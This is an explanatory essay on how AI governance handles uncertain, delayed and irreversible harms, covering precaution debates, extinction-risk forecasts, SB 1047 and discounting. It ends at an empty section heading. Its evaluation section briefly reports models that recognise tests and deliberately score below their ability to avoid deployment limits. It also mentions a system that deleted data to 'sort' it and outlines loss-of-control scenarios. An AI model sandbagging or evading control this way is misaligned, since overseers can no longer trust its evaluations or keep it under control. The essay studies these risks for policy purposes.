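# How AI governance handles uncertain and long-term harms

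## Uncertain, delayed and irreversible harms, and the bodies that regulate them

AI governance is the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns familiar harms, such as fraud, unfair hiring software and fabricated sexual images, which already have victims and complaints. A newer part concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing computer code and operating other software. Some of the harms people fear from these models have never happened. Others may be under way before anyone can measure them, and a few would be very hard to undo. Governments and AI companies have been writing rules for such harms since about 2023, mostly without the statistics that safety rules are usually based on.

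### Four features that people run together

Phrases like "long-term risk" and "catastrophic risk" tend to cover four different features of a harm. Its probability may be unknown. Its cause may not exist yet. Visible damage may appear long after the cause. And the damage, or the step that leads to it, may be irreversible. A harm can have one of these features without the others.

Nobody knows how likely it is that someone will build a pathogen with an AI model's help, though the route is fairly clear. A model gives a novice the kind of laboratory advice that used to take years of training to acquire. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts prepared for governments, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is less clear whether such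 help brings a novice much closer to a weapon. Researchers test this with "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The earlier studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, though they had few participants and used older models. A more recent one found substantial help. Even that study used stand-in tasks, because weapons treaties and national security laws make it legally risky to test the real thing, and an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. No data connect these findings to a yearly probability of an attack, though the harm from an attack would come quickly.

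Loss of control over a future AI system is the usual example of a harm that would start late. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) could not work alone for long enough. That judgement may not hold for long, because they also report that the time horizons over which agents can work on their own had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. Working alone for longer is only one of the requirements, and a model that can do it may still follow instructions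 fully. But when one requirement changes this fast, it is hard to predict when the harm could occur.

With gradual dependence on AI, the cause is already present but the damage has yet to show. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after their clinics introduced AI support. In another, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. Both results are limited. The first covers one skill over a few months, and the second is a correlation in self-reported answers, so people who already think less critically may use AI more. The larger fear is that people who have lost the habit of making decisions will also be unable to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, and that many small losses will add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues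 call possibilities of this kind "highly speculative". A regulator could nevertheless measure the cause today, for instance by counting how often hospital staff overrule the software, whereas loss of control does not yet have a cause to measure.

The release of a model's weights is a nearly pure case of irreversibility, since there is no doubt about whether or when it happened. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model produces. A developer can keep them private or publish them for anyone to download, as with "open-weight" models. Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but private copies survive, the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An irreversible release need not be harmful, and open weights are useful to researchers and small firms that could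 never afford to train a model themselves. But the developer has to judge whether the model is harmless before releasing it.

Real cases combine uncertainty, delay and irreversibility. Loss of control, for example, has an unknown probability, would begin late, and is by definition close to irreversible. It still helps to identify which feature causes the difficulty, because each calls for a different remedy. Better research can narrow down an unknown probability, but it cannot recall a file after thousands of people have downloaded it.

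### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), and a version of the distinction is now standard. Risk is a possible harm whose probability people can estimate from evidence. A motor insurer deals in risk because it can use millions of past claims to predict, with some confidence, how many drivers will crash next year. Uncertainty is a possible harm for which nobody can make such an estimate. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the account of how the world works that would produce them.

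The AI-aided pathogen is closer to plain uncertainty. Experts know the steps that lead to a weapon but lack numbers for each step. Loss of control is a case of deep uncertainty. Some experts think that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this split to different views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and describe loss of control as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". More data of the present kind might not settle the disagreement.

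People can put a probability on any belief, and forecasters do so for AI. But these probabilities are judgements, and two careful forecasters can reach very different ones from the same facts. The laws use the terms "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" for harms that are, in Knight's sense, uncertainties rather than risks.

### Why accident records help so little

Safety regulators ordinarily learn from accidents, as they do in aviation. Investigators identify the failed component or misread instrument behind a crash, and the regulator then changes the rules for every aircraft of that type. After decades, the accident record is long enough for regulators to require a stated level of reliability. This approach works only if accidents are frequent enough to count, small enough for society to survive, and traceable to a cause, and if new aircraft resemble earlier ones.

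The harms above fail to meet these conditions in different ways. A society would not want to learn about engineered pathogens from a series of outbreaks. Loss of control has no past cases to learn from. Gradual dependence may eventually cause a lot of damage, but it will be hard to attribute that damage to one product or to distinguish it from a temporary adjustment to a new tool. Lessons from a bad weight release can be applied only to the next model, since nobody can withdraw the first. Models also change so quickly that a clean record for one generation is weak evidence about its successor.

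Developers test models extensively before release, but this testing is so far a weak substitute for the evidence that accidents provide. Performance in tests does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one of their examples, researchers retrained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored below their ability when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Developers therefore cannot offer the quantified assurance that regulators often demand in mature safety-critical industries.

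Not every harm from AI is like this. Scams and AI-made sexual images leave victims and a growing body of cases, so a regulator can deal with them more or less in the ordinary way, although systematic figures are scarce even for these harms.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers thus have to choose before the facts are known, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They write that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They add elsewhere that an early rule may be harmful as well as useless. The choice is harder because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

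Much of the relevant evidence already exists inside AI companies, which know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. They also have models more capable than any that outsiders can examine. Instead of only waiting for more evidence, a government can act early by requiring companies to report some of this information before it decides what a safe model is. Several of the newer laws do roughly that. A mistaken reporting duty does less damage than a mistaken ban, though reports will not help much with a harm that nobody, including the developer, knows how to measure.

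### Who makes the rules, and which of them bind

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law defines the category differently. Few companies can build one because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Many rules define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, although it doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, often by promising to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Twelve companies published or updated one in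 2025.

The EU has the broadest law. Its AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, eight of them banned since February 2025. Most of these practices, such as social scoring, cause familiar harms. The Act covers uncertain and long-term harms mainly through separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as BISI, a British think tank, had said they would in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its commentary on the Safety Report.

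In the United States, the states have passed laws on frontier models, while the federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

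| Regime | What it is | Does it bind? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU-wide law, with a part on general-purpose models | Yes | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Guidance on how to comply with that part of the Act | No; companies choose to sign | July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | State law on frontier developers | Yes | January 2026 |
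| New York, RAISE Act | State law on frontier developers | Yes, once in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State law on frontier developers | Yes, once in effect | Start of 2027 |
| US federal accord | Promises by six companies to the White House | No | 29 September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models by agreement with developers | No; Parliament had passed no frontier-model statute by the end of 2025 | November 2023 |
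| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services for the public; AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | The Measures bind; the Framework does not | August 2023 (Measures); 2025 (Framework 2.0) |
| Company safety frameworks | Developers' own policies on severe risks | Not by themselves | 2023 |
| International bodies | UN scientific panel on AI; G7 scheme for company reports | No | 2025 |

Binding and voluntary measures overlap. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice by December 2025, and they use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Safety frameworks also began as voluntary documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and California now requires large developers to do so. Where no law enforced them, companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others, according to a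 study cited by Bengio and colleagues.

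## The precautionary principle and its critics

The evidence dilemma is older than AI. Environmental lawyers faced it with chemicals that could do decades of damage while scientists still disagreed about the risks. They responded with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before it is proven. The principle now comes up frequently in debates about AI, where one side often defends a mild version while the other attacks a severe one. The versions differ in how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what a government may or must then do.

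### Weak, strong and conditional versions

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". It sets no minimum level of evidence for those threats. The rule is weak because it excludes only one reason for delay and doesn't oblige anyone to act. A government that ignored a danger because every remedy was too expensive would still comply with it.

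Strong versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. Under the UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature, anyone proposing an activity likely to endanger nature must show that its benefits outweigh the damage, and the activity should not go ahead while its possible ill effects remain poorly understood. A rule like this would stop every frontier model, because nobody fully understands what these models can do and the tests are too weak to find out. But milder forms of burden-shifting are common in law. For example, a drug company must satisfy regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

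The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle course. Under it, the principle applies when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect, have evaluated it as fully as they can, and still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials then have to judge how much risk society should accept, which the Commission calls "an eminently political responsibility". They may do nothing, fund research, issue a recommendation or pass a binding law. If they act, the measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat like cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. Authorities may require the producer to supply the missing evidence, but the Commission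 declined to make this a general rule. Precautionary measures are provisional but have no expiry date. They last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on people.

The EU's AI Act never names the precautionary principle, even though the Court of Justice treats it as a general principle of EU law. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, argues that this is typical. In her account, European environmental law accepts uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas digital law follows innovation and treats uncertainty as a temporary gap that better data will fill. Recital 110 of the Act partly supports her view. It describes systemic risks in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and people can foresee only harms they already know something about.

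However, the Act's duties for the most capable models are more precautionary than its vocabulary. They apply because of a model's abilities or the computation used to train it, before the model has caused any harm. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models, not as a measurable category. A provider that disagrees with the classification may try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, so a small part of the burden of proof moves to the company. In practice, the Act is closest to the conditional version of the precautionary principle that the Commission set out in 2000.

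### Choosing the best worst case

Some philosophers and lawyers have looked for a version of the precautionary principle that is strong enough to guide action but doesn't stop everything. A leading candidate is Stephen Gardiner's, from *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who examines it at length, explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that it relies on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner imagines a choice between a gamble that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You might well try for the $100 if you knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, but if you had no idea of the odds, you would be wiser to choose the second gamble.

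Maximin is a bad rule for most of life, since anyone who followed it everywhere would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore takes from the philosopher John Rawls a set of conditions under which it makes sense, and adds that the threat must be realistic. Applied to AI, they give roughly this argument:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.
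2. Such a catastrophe is a realistic possibility, and it would be unacceptable.
3. People would lose little that they care about by taking precautions against it.
4. Governments should therefore choose the policy with the best worst case, which means taking the precautions.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues for applying maximin to AI, which he calls "a prime example" of a technology that warrants it. He says less about the downsides of precautions than Gardiner does, although he accepts that regulation would be wrong if policymakers judged that the lost benefits outweighed the harms. He mostly tries to show that the danger is real enough to take into account, which is difficult because he also holds that nobody can calculate it.

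### Do the probability estimates mean anything?

Tokson was replying to two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who think policymakers should disregard estimates of extinction risk. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that these estimates have no trustworthy basis. Motor insurers can estimate risk from past claims. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although none has happened in human history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which the paper calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

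A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare dangers are reliable, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event is reported as one in a hundred. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The same rules can penalize underestimates severely, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to guess high. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

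Tokson answers that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by dividing the scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. In his scenario, someone builds AI that is more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and the less capable species loses out to the more capable one. Each step has partial precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system that was supposed to sort data quickly did so by deleting the data, and *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) collects further examples of systems that went against their designers' intentions. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

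These precedents make the scenario harder to dismiss as fantasy, but they don't provide a usable estimate of its probability. If the probability of each of the three steps could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that animal extinctions aren't evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

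Yet their criticism weakens the worst-case argument less than it seems to. If nobody can estimate the odds, the argument's first premise is true, and maximin is meant for that situation. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that the catastrophe isn't a realistic possibility. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle, despite their other disagreements, agree that it applies to realistic threats and not to "a far-fetched fantasy". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI forecasts with forecasts of an alien landing, but the comparison is about how much authority a bare number has. They give no independent proof that an AI catastrophe is equally far-fetched.

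Their better argument is about legitimacy. They write that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this standard would strike down much of existing law. Governments acted on climate change and pandemics while estimates were still rough, though he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

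The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt measures that would be worth having even if the extinction risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. That expectation is also a prediction about something that has never happened, so it is open to the same doubts as the forecasts they criticise.

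### What the forecasting record shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the clearest picture of how far informed people disagree. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Group | Low end (25th percentile) | Median | High end (75th percentile) |
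|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These forecasts are an example of deep uncertainty. The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of about eight, and the experts' high end is at least 100 times the superforecasters' low end. Few people changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

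Tokson relies on a higher figure, writing that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, supports this only in part, because the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been more worried, or more excited, than the rest. Still, many specialists take the danger seriously, which is a reason to treat the threat as realistic but not to treat 10% as a measured probability.

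Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's near-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July of that year. Both groups had also underestimated how quickly models would improve on two standard tests, MATH for mathematics and MMLU for general knowledge.

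This weakens one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that anyone who trusts these extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They based it on research in other fields, where specialists had forecast worse than trained generalists. On these questions about AI, the specialists were also wrong, but by less than the superforecasters. However, the near-term results bear on Tokson's step about how soon very capable AI arrives, not on whether such systems will have goals that conflict with ours or whether safeguards will hold. A forecaster who had expected very capable AI by 2060 and now expects it by 2030 has no automatic reason to raise an extinction estimate for 2100, except that people will have had less time to prepare. A few years of rapid progress also make anyone who tends to guess high look like a better forecaster than they are.

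Regulators may be able to work with a range rather than a single number. Sunstein thinks that total ignorance of the odds is "pretty rare", and that officials can often at least set bounds. They can then use break-even analysis. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. A low-cost precaution against a huge loss might pass the same test at the bottom of any plausible range. But officials would also need to know how much the precaution reduces the danger, and for AI nobody has good figures for that either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it will appear to justify any measure.

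### The cost of precaution

The premise that precautions cost little is the weakest part of the argument. Sunstein observes that the argument is nearly trivial if precautions are cheap, since people should obviously pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Without that premise, maximin can require enormous sacrifices. If governments eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, he writes, the world would lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. It could spend everything it has on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability and have nothing left for the dangers that were very likely.

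*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that almost every version of the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks derived from the principle fit large language models badly, and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. Sunstein himself, in the earlier article *Maximin*, warns that worst cases may have a counterpart in "miracles", meaning very large benefits of low or unknown probability. Benefits lost to precaution, such as a medicine that AI would have discovered, are hard to count because nobody sees them.

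Precautions can also create dangers. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including regulation, because every course carries some risk. Nuclear power is the standard example. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites figures showing that 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it, and questions whether avoiding nuclear power was the cautious choice, given what we now know about climate change. A pause in AI development could backfire in a similar way, for instance if only the careful countries paused.

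This objection is decisive against a rule that bans anything whose safety is unproven, but it is much weaker against the other versions. Principle 15 bans nothing, and the Commission's version requires officials to consider the dangers of acting as well as those of waiting. Maximin ranks options by their worst cases rather than vetoing every option with a bad one, so it fails to give an answer only when the worst cases are about equally bad. That could happen with AI if, for example, a halt by one country allowed a reckless rival to build the same system. The decision would then have to be based on something else.

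Martin Peterson argues that the principle contradicts other rules that sensible people accept. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates and extends his proof. Suppose that the principle ranks options purely by their chance of disaster, so that the safer option wins and options with equal chances tie. Two plans for releasing an AI model each carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If no disaster occurs, Plan A has a 90% chance of speeding up medical research and Plan B has a 10% chance. Under the principle, the plans tie. Yet nearly everyone also accepts that, other things being equal, a smaller chance of a bad result is better. That rule clearly favors Plan A, so nobody can follow both.

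The natural fix is to let other considerations break ties between equally dangerous options, and Stewart concedes that a defender might want to do so. Peterson has a separate proof against a version without the rule about ties. It assumes, roughly, that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of disaster, which a very strict believer in precaution would deny. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that the proofs cover only cases where people can compare the relevant probabilities and values, and that the principle is meant for cases where they can't. Stewart shows that contradictions remain even when many of these comparisons are impossible. His result is a good reason not to rank policies by their chance of disaster alone. It has less force against Gardiner's use of maximin, which applies only where nobody knows figures like the 90% and 10% in the example, and none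 against the Commission's version, which never told officials to consider only the chance of disaster.

Sunstein's position is closer to Gardiner's than his objections might suggest. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't mean very large losses. If catastrophe is a real possibility but its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable. "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it," he writes. Under these conditions, the argument supports inexpensive measures, such as testing and emergency planning, much better than it supports a long halt to AI development. How long a government can reasonably wait depends partly on the value of what it would learn in the meantime.

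### How often precaution turns out to be a false alarm

Critics often say that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and found four in which a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation had later proved unnecessary: the response to swine flu in the United States in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others involved a real risk, an open scientific question, an alarm that never led to regulation, or a trade-off between two risks. The four mistakes mainly cost money, but the swine flu vaccination campaign also led to some deaths.

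Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures show that the critics' favourite examples are mostly poor ones. But the four false alarms they found among 88 cases don't give an error rate for precautionary regulation, because they drew the cases from published complaints, not from a list of all precautionary measures. The result also depends on their own judgement of each case, and some of the cases still unresolved in 2013 may yet turn out to be false alarms. A study of this kind also can't easily find products that were never developed because of a rule. The cases come largely from fields like chemicals, food and disease, where a mistaken restriction usually affects one substance or practice, whereas a mistaken restriction on general-purpose AI could hold back many industries at once.

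### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a precautionary law on frontier models in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

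Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports to the state attorney general, and protected whistleblowers. The attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

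The bill was milder than the strong precautionary principle. Developers did not have to prove that a model was safe or wait for a licence, and "reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. The bill was still precautionary because its duties applied before any such harm had occurred. While it awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Tokson called it "a small step in the right direction".

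Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that the bill asked for little more than the leading companies had already promised, and that its thresholds spared small firms. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle such risks, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt academic research and open-weight development, because the original developer might have to answer for what other people did with a model. Other opponents said the state was legislating against science fiction when it should attend to the ordinary harm AI was already doing.

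Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill selected models. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive ones, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

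Some of Newsom's reasons conflict. If small models may be equally dangerous, a cautious legislator would extend the bill to them, but that would have added to the burden on innovation that also worried him. Regulating by use, which he preferred, works better for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee every use. In September 2025 he signed the same senator's narrower SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

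## Discounting, irreversibility and the value of waiting

Governor Newsom wanted better evidence before California regulated frontier models. Waiting for evidence has advantages and drawbacks, which economists weigh using discounting and option value. For decades, agencies dealing with matters like dams and pollution have used discounting to convert a future loss into today's money and compare it with the cost of preventing that loss. Option value is what people gain by putting off an irreversible step until they know more, and it underlies much of the 2026 debate about slowing AI down.

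### What a distant loss is worth today

A loss of D dollars in t years has a present value of D / (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. If an AI system will cause $1 billion of damage in 50 years, preventing it is worth about $34 million today at a rate of 7%, $228 million at 3% and $372 million at 2%. An agency using 7% would reject a $100 million safeguard that an agency using 2% would adopt.

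| When $1 billion of damage occurs | Value today at 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $508 million | $744 million | $820 million |
| In 50 years | $34 million | $228 million | $372 million |
| In 100 years | $1 million | $52 million | $138 million |

The usual justification for discounting is that money grows. Someone who invests $34 million at 7% will have $1 billion in 50 years and can pay for $1 billion of damage then. People will probably also be richer by then, so each dollar will matter less to them. Both reasons weaken when the damage is a catastrophe. A fund cannot compensate people who have died, and a disaster that shrank the economy would leave the survivors poorer, which is a reason to give their losses more weight.

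Nobody knows the right discount rate for half a century ahead. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman handled this uncertainty by averaging the present values that the possible rates produce. If 7% and 2% are equally likely to be right, a $1 billion loss in 50 years is worth the average of $34 million and $372 million today, or about $203 million. A single rate of 3.2% would give the same answer. For a loss in 100 years, the equivalent rate drops to 2.7%, because the high rate contributes less to the average the further away the loss is.

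For AI, the date of a harm is often as uncertain as the discount rate. At a 7% rate, a harm five years away has about 21 times the present value of the same harm 50 years away, but at 2% it has only about 2.4 times. The choice of rate mostly doesn't matter to people who expect loss of control within a few years, but it matters much more for slow harms, such as gradual dependence on AI.

### Circular A-4

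Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells US federal agencies how to do these calculations. The 2003 version requires results at both 3%, roughly the return on long-term government debt, and 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private investment. When a rule affects later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate. For rules with yearly costs or benefits of about $1 billion or more, they must also formally analyse the uncertainty. The 2003 version does not explicitly discuss catastrophes or human extinction.

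Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed that agencies start with a numerical cost-benefit analysis even for extreme risks, and then make a written case for the policy that did not depend on the numbers alone. He also proposed an executive order requiring them to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field. At the time, no public cost-benefit assessment had tried to put a value on regulating hostile or misaligned AI.

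Phillips-Robins also rejects the idea of deep uncertainty, at least for policymakers. He argues that an official who declines to act has bet that acting would cost more than it saves, and so has used a probability even if nobody wrote it down. This is true, but the bet reveals very little about that probability. An agency that refuses to spend $100 million to prevent a $1 trillion loss has shown only that it puts the chance of the loss below one in 10,000, and it may have no good reason for doing so.

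In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the circular with a version that set a main rate of 2% and slightly lower rates for effects many decades away. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one. This brought back the 3% and 7% rates and the text that Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. The change matters less for AI than for areas such as pollution, because Circular A-4 covers only the formal rules that federal agencies write, and the main US measures on frontier models are state laws and a voluntary accord.

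### When the worst outcomes swamp the calculation

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. This works well if extreme losses are rare enough. Suppose a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. Then each tenfold step adds only a tenth as much to the total as the step before, and the largest disasters hardly count. If a loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, every step adds the same amount, so the total depends on how many steps there are. If there is no limit to how large a disaster can be, the total is infinite.

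A distribution has a "fat tail" when extreme outcomes stay fairly likely, as they do for wars and pandemics. Weitzman argued in his "dismal theorem" that fat tails can break standard cost-benefit analysis. He assumed that a lost dollar matters more the poorer a society is, and that people have too little data on extreme outcomes to rule them out. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe can become infinite, so society should pay almost everything it has to avoid the danger. Discounting doesn't change this, because any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

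His example was climate change. As Phillips-Robins explains it, climate scientists saw about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. There is little chance of more than six degrees if the tail of the distribution is thin, but the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1% if it is fat. The evidence did not show whether the tail was thin or fat, and there is far less evidence for AI.

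One reply is that losses have a limit. Nothing worse than extinction can happen to humanity, and people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of dying for ordinary benefits. Phillips-Robins accepts this but notes that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million if the danger is immediate, and about $20 million if it is 50 years away and the discount rate is 7%. A limit ten times higher would make both figures ten times larger.

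So the reply makes the sum finite but doesn't settle how much an agency should spend. Taken literally, a calculation like this might have stopped research with particle accelerators, which some scientists once thought had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to make a written case as well, and would treat the numbers as a hint about the direction of policy.

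### The value of keeping a choice open

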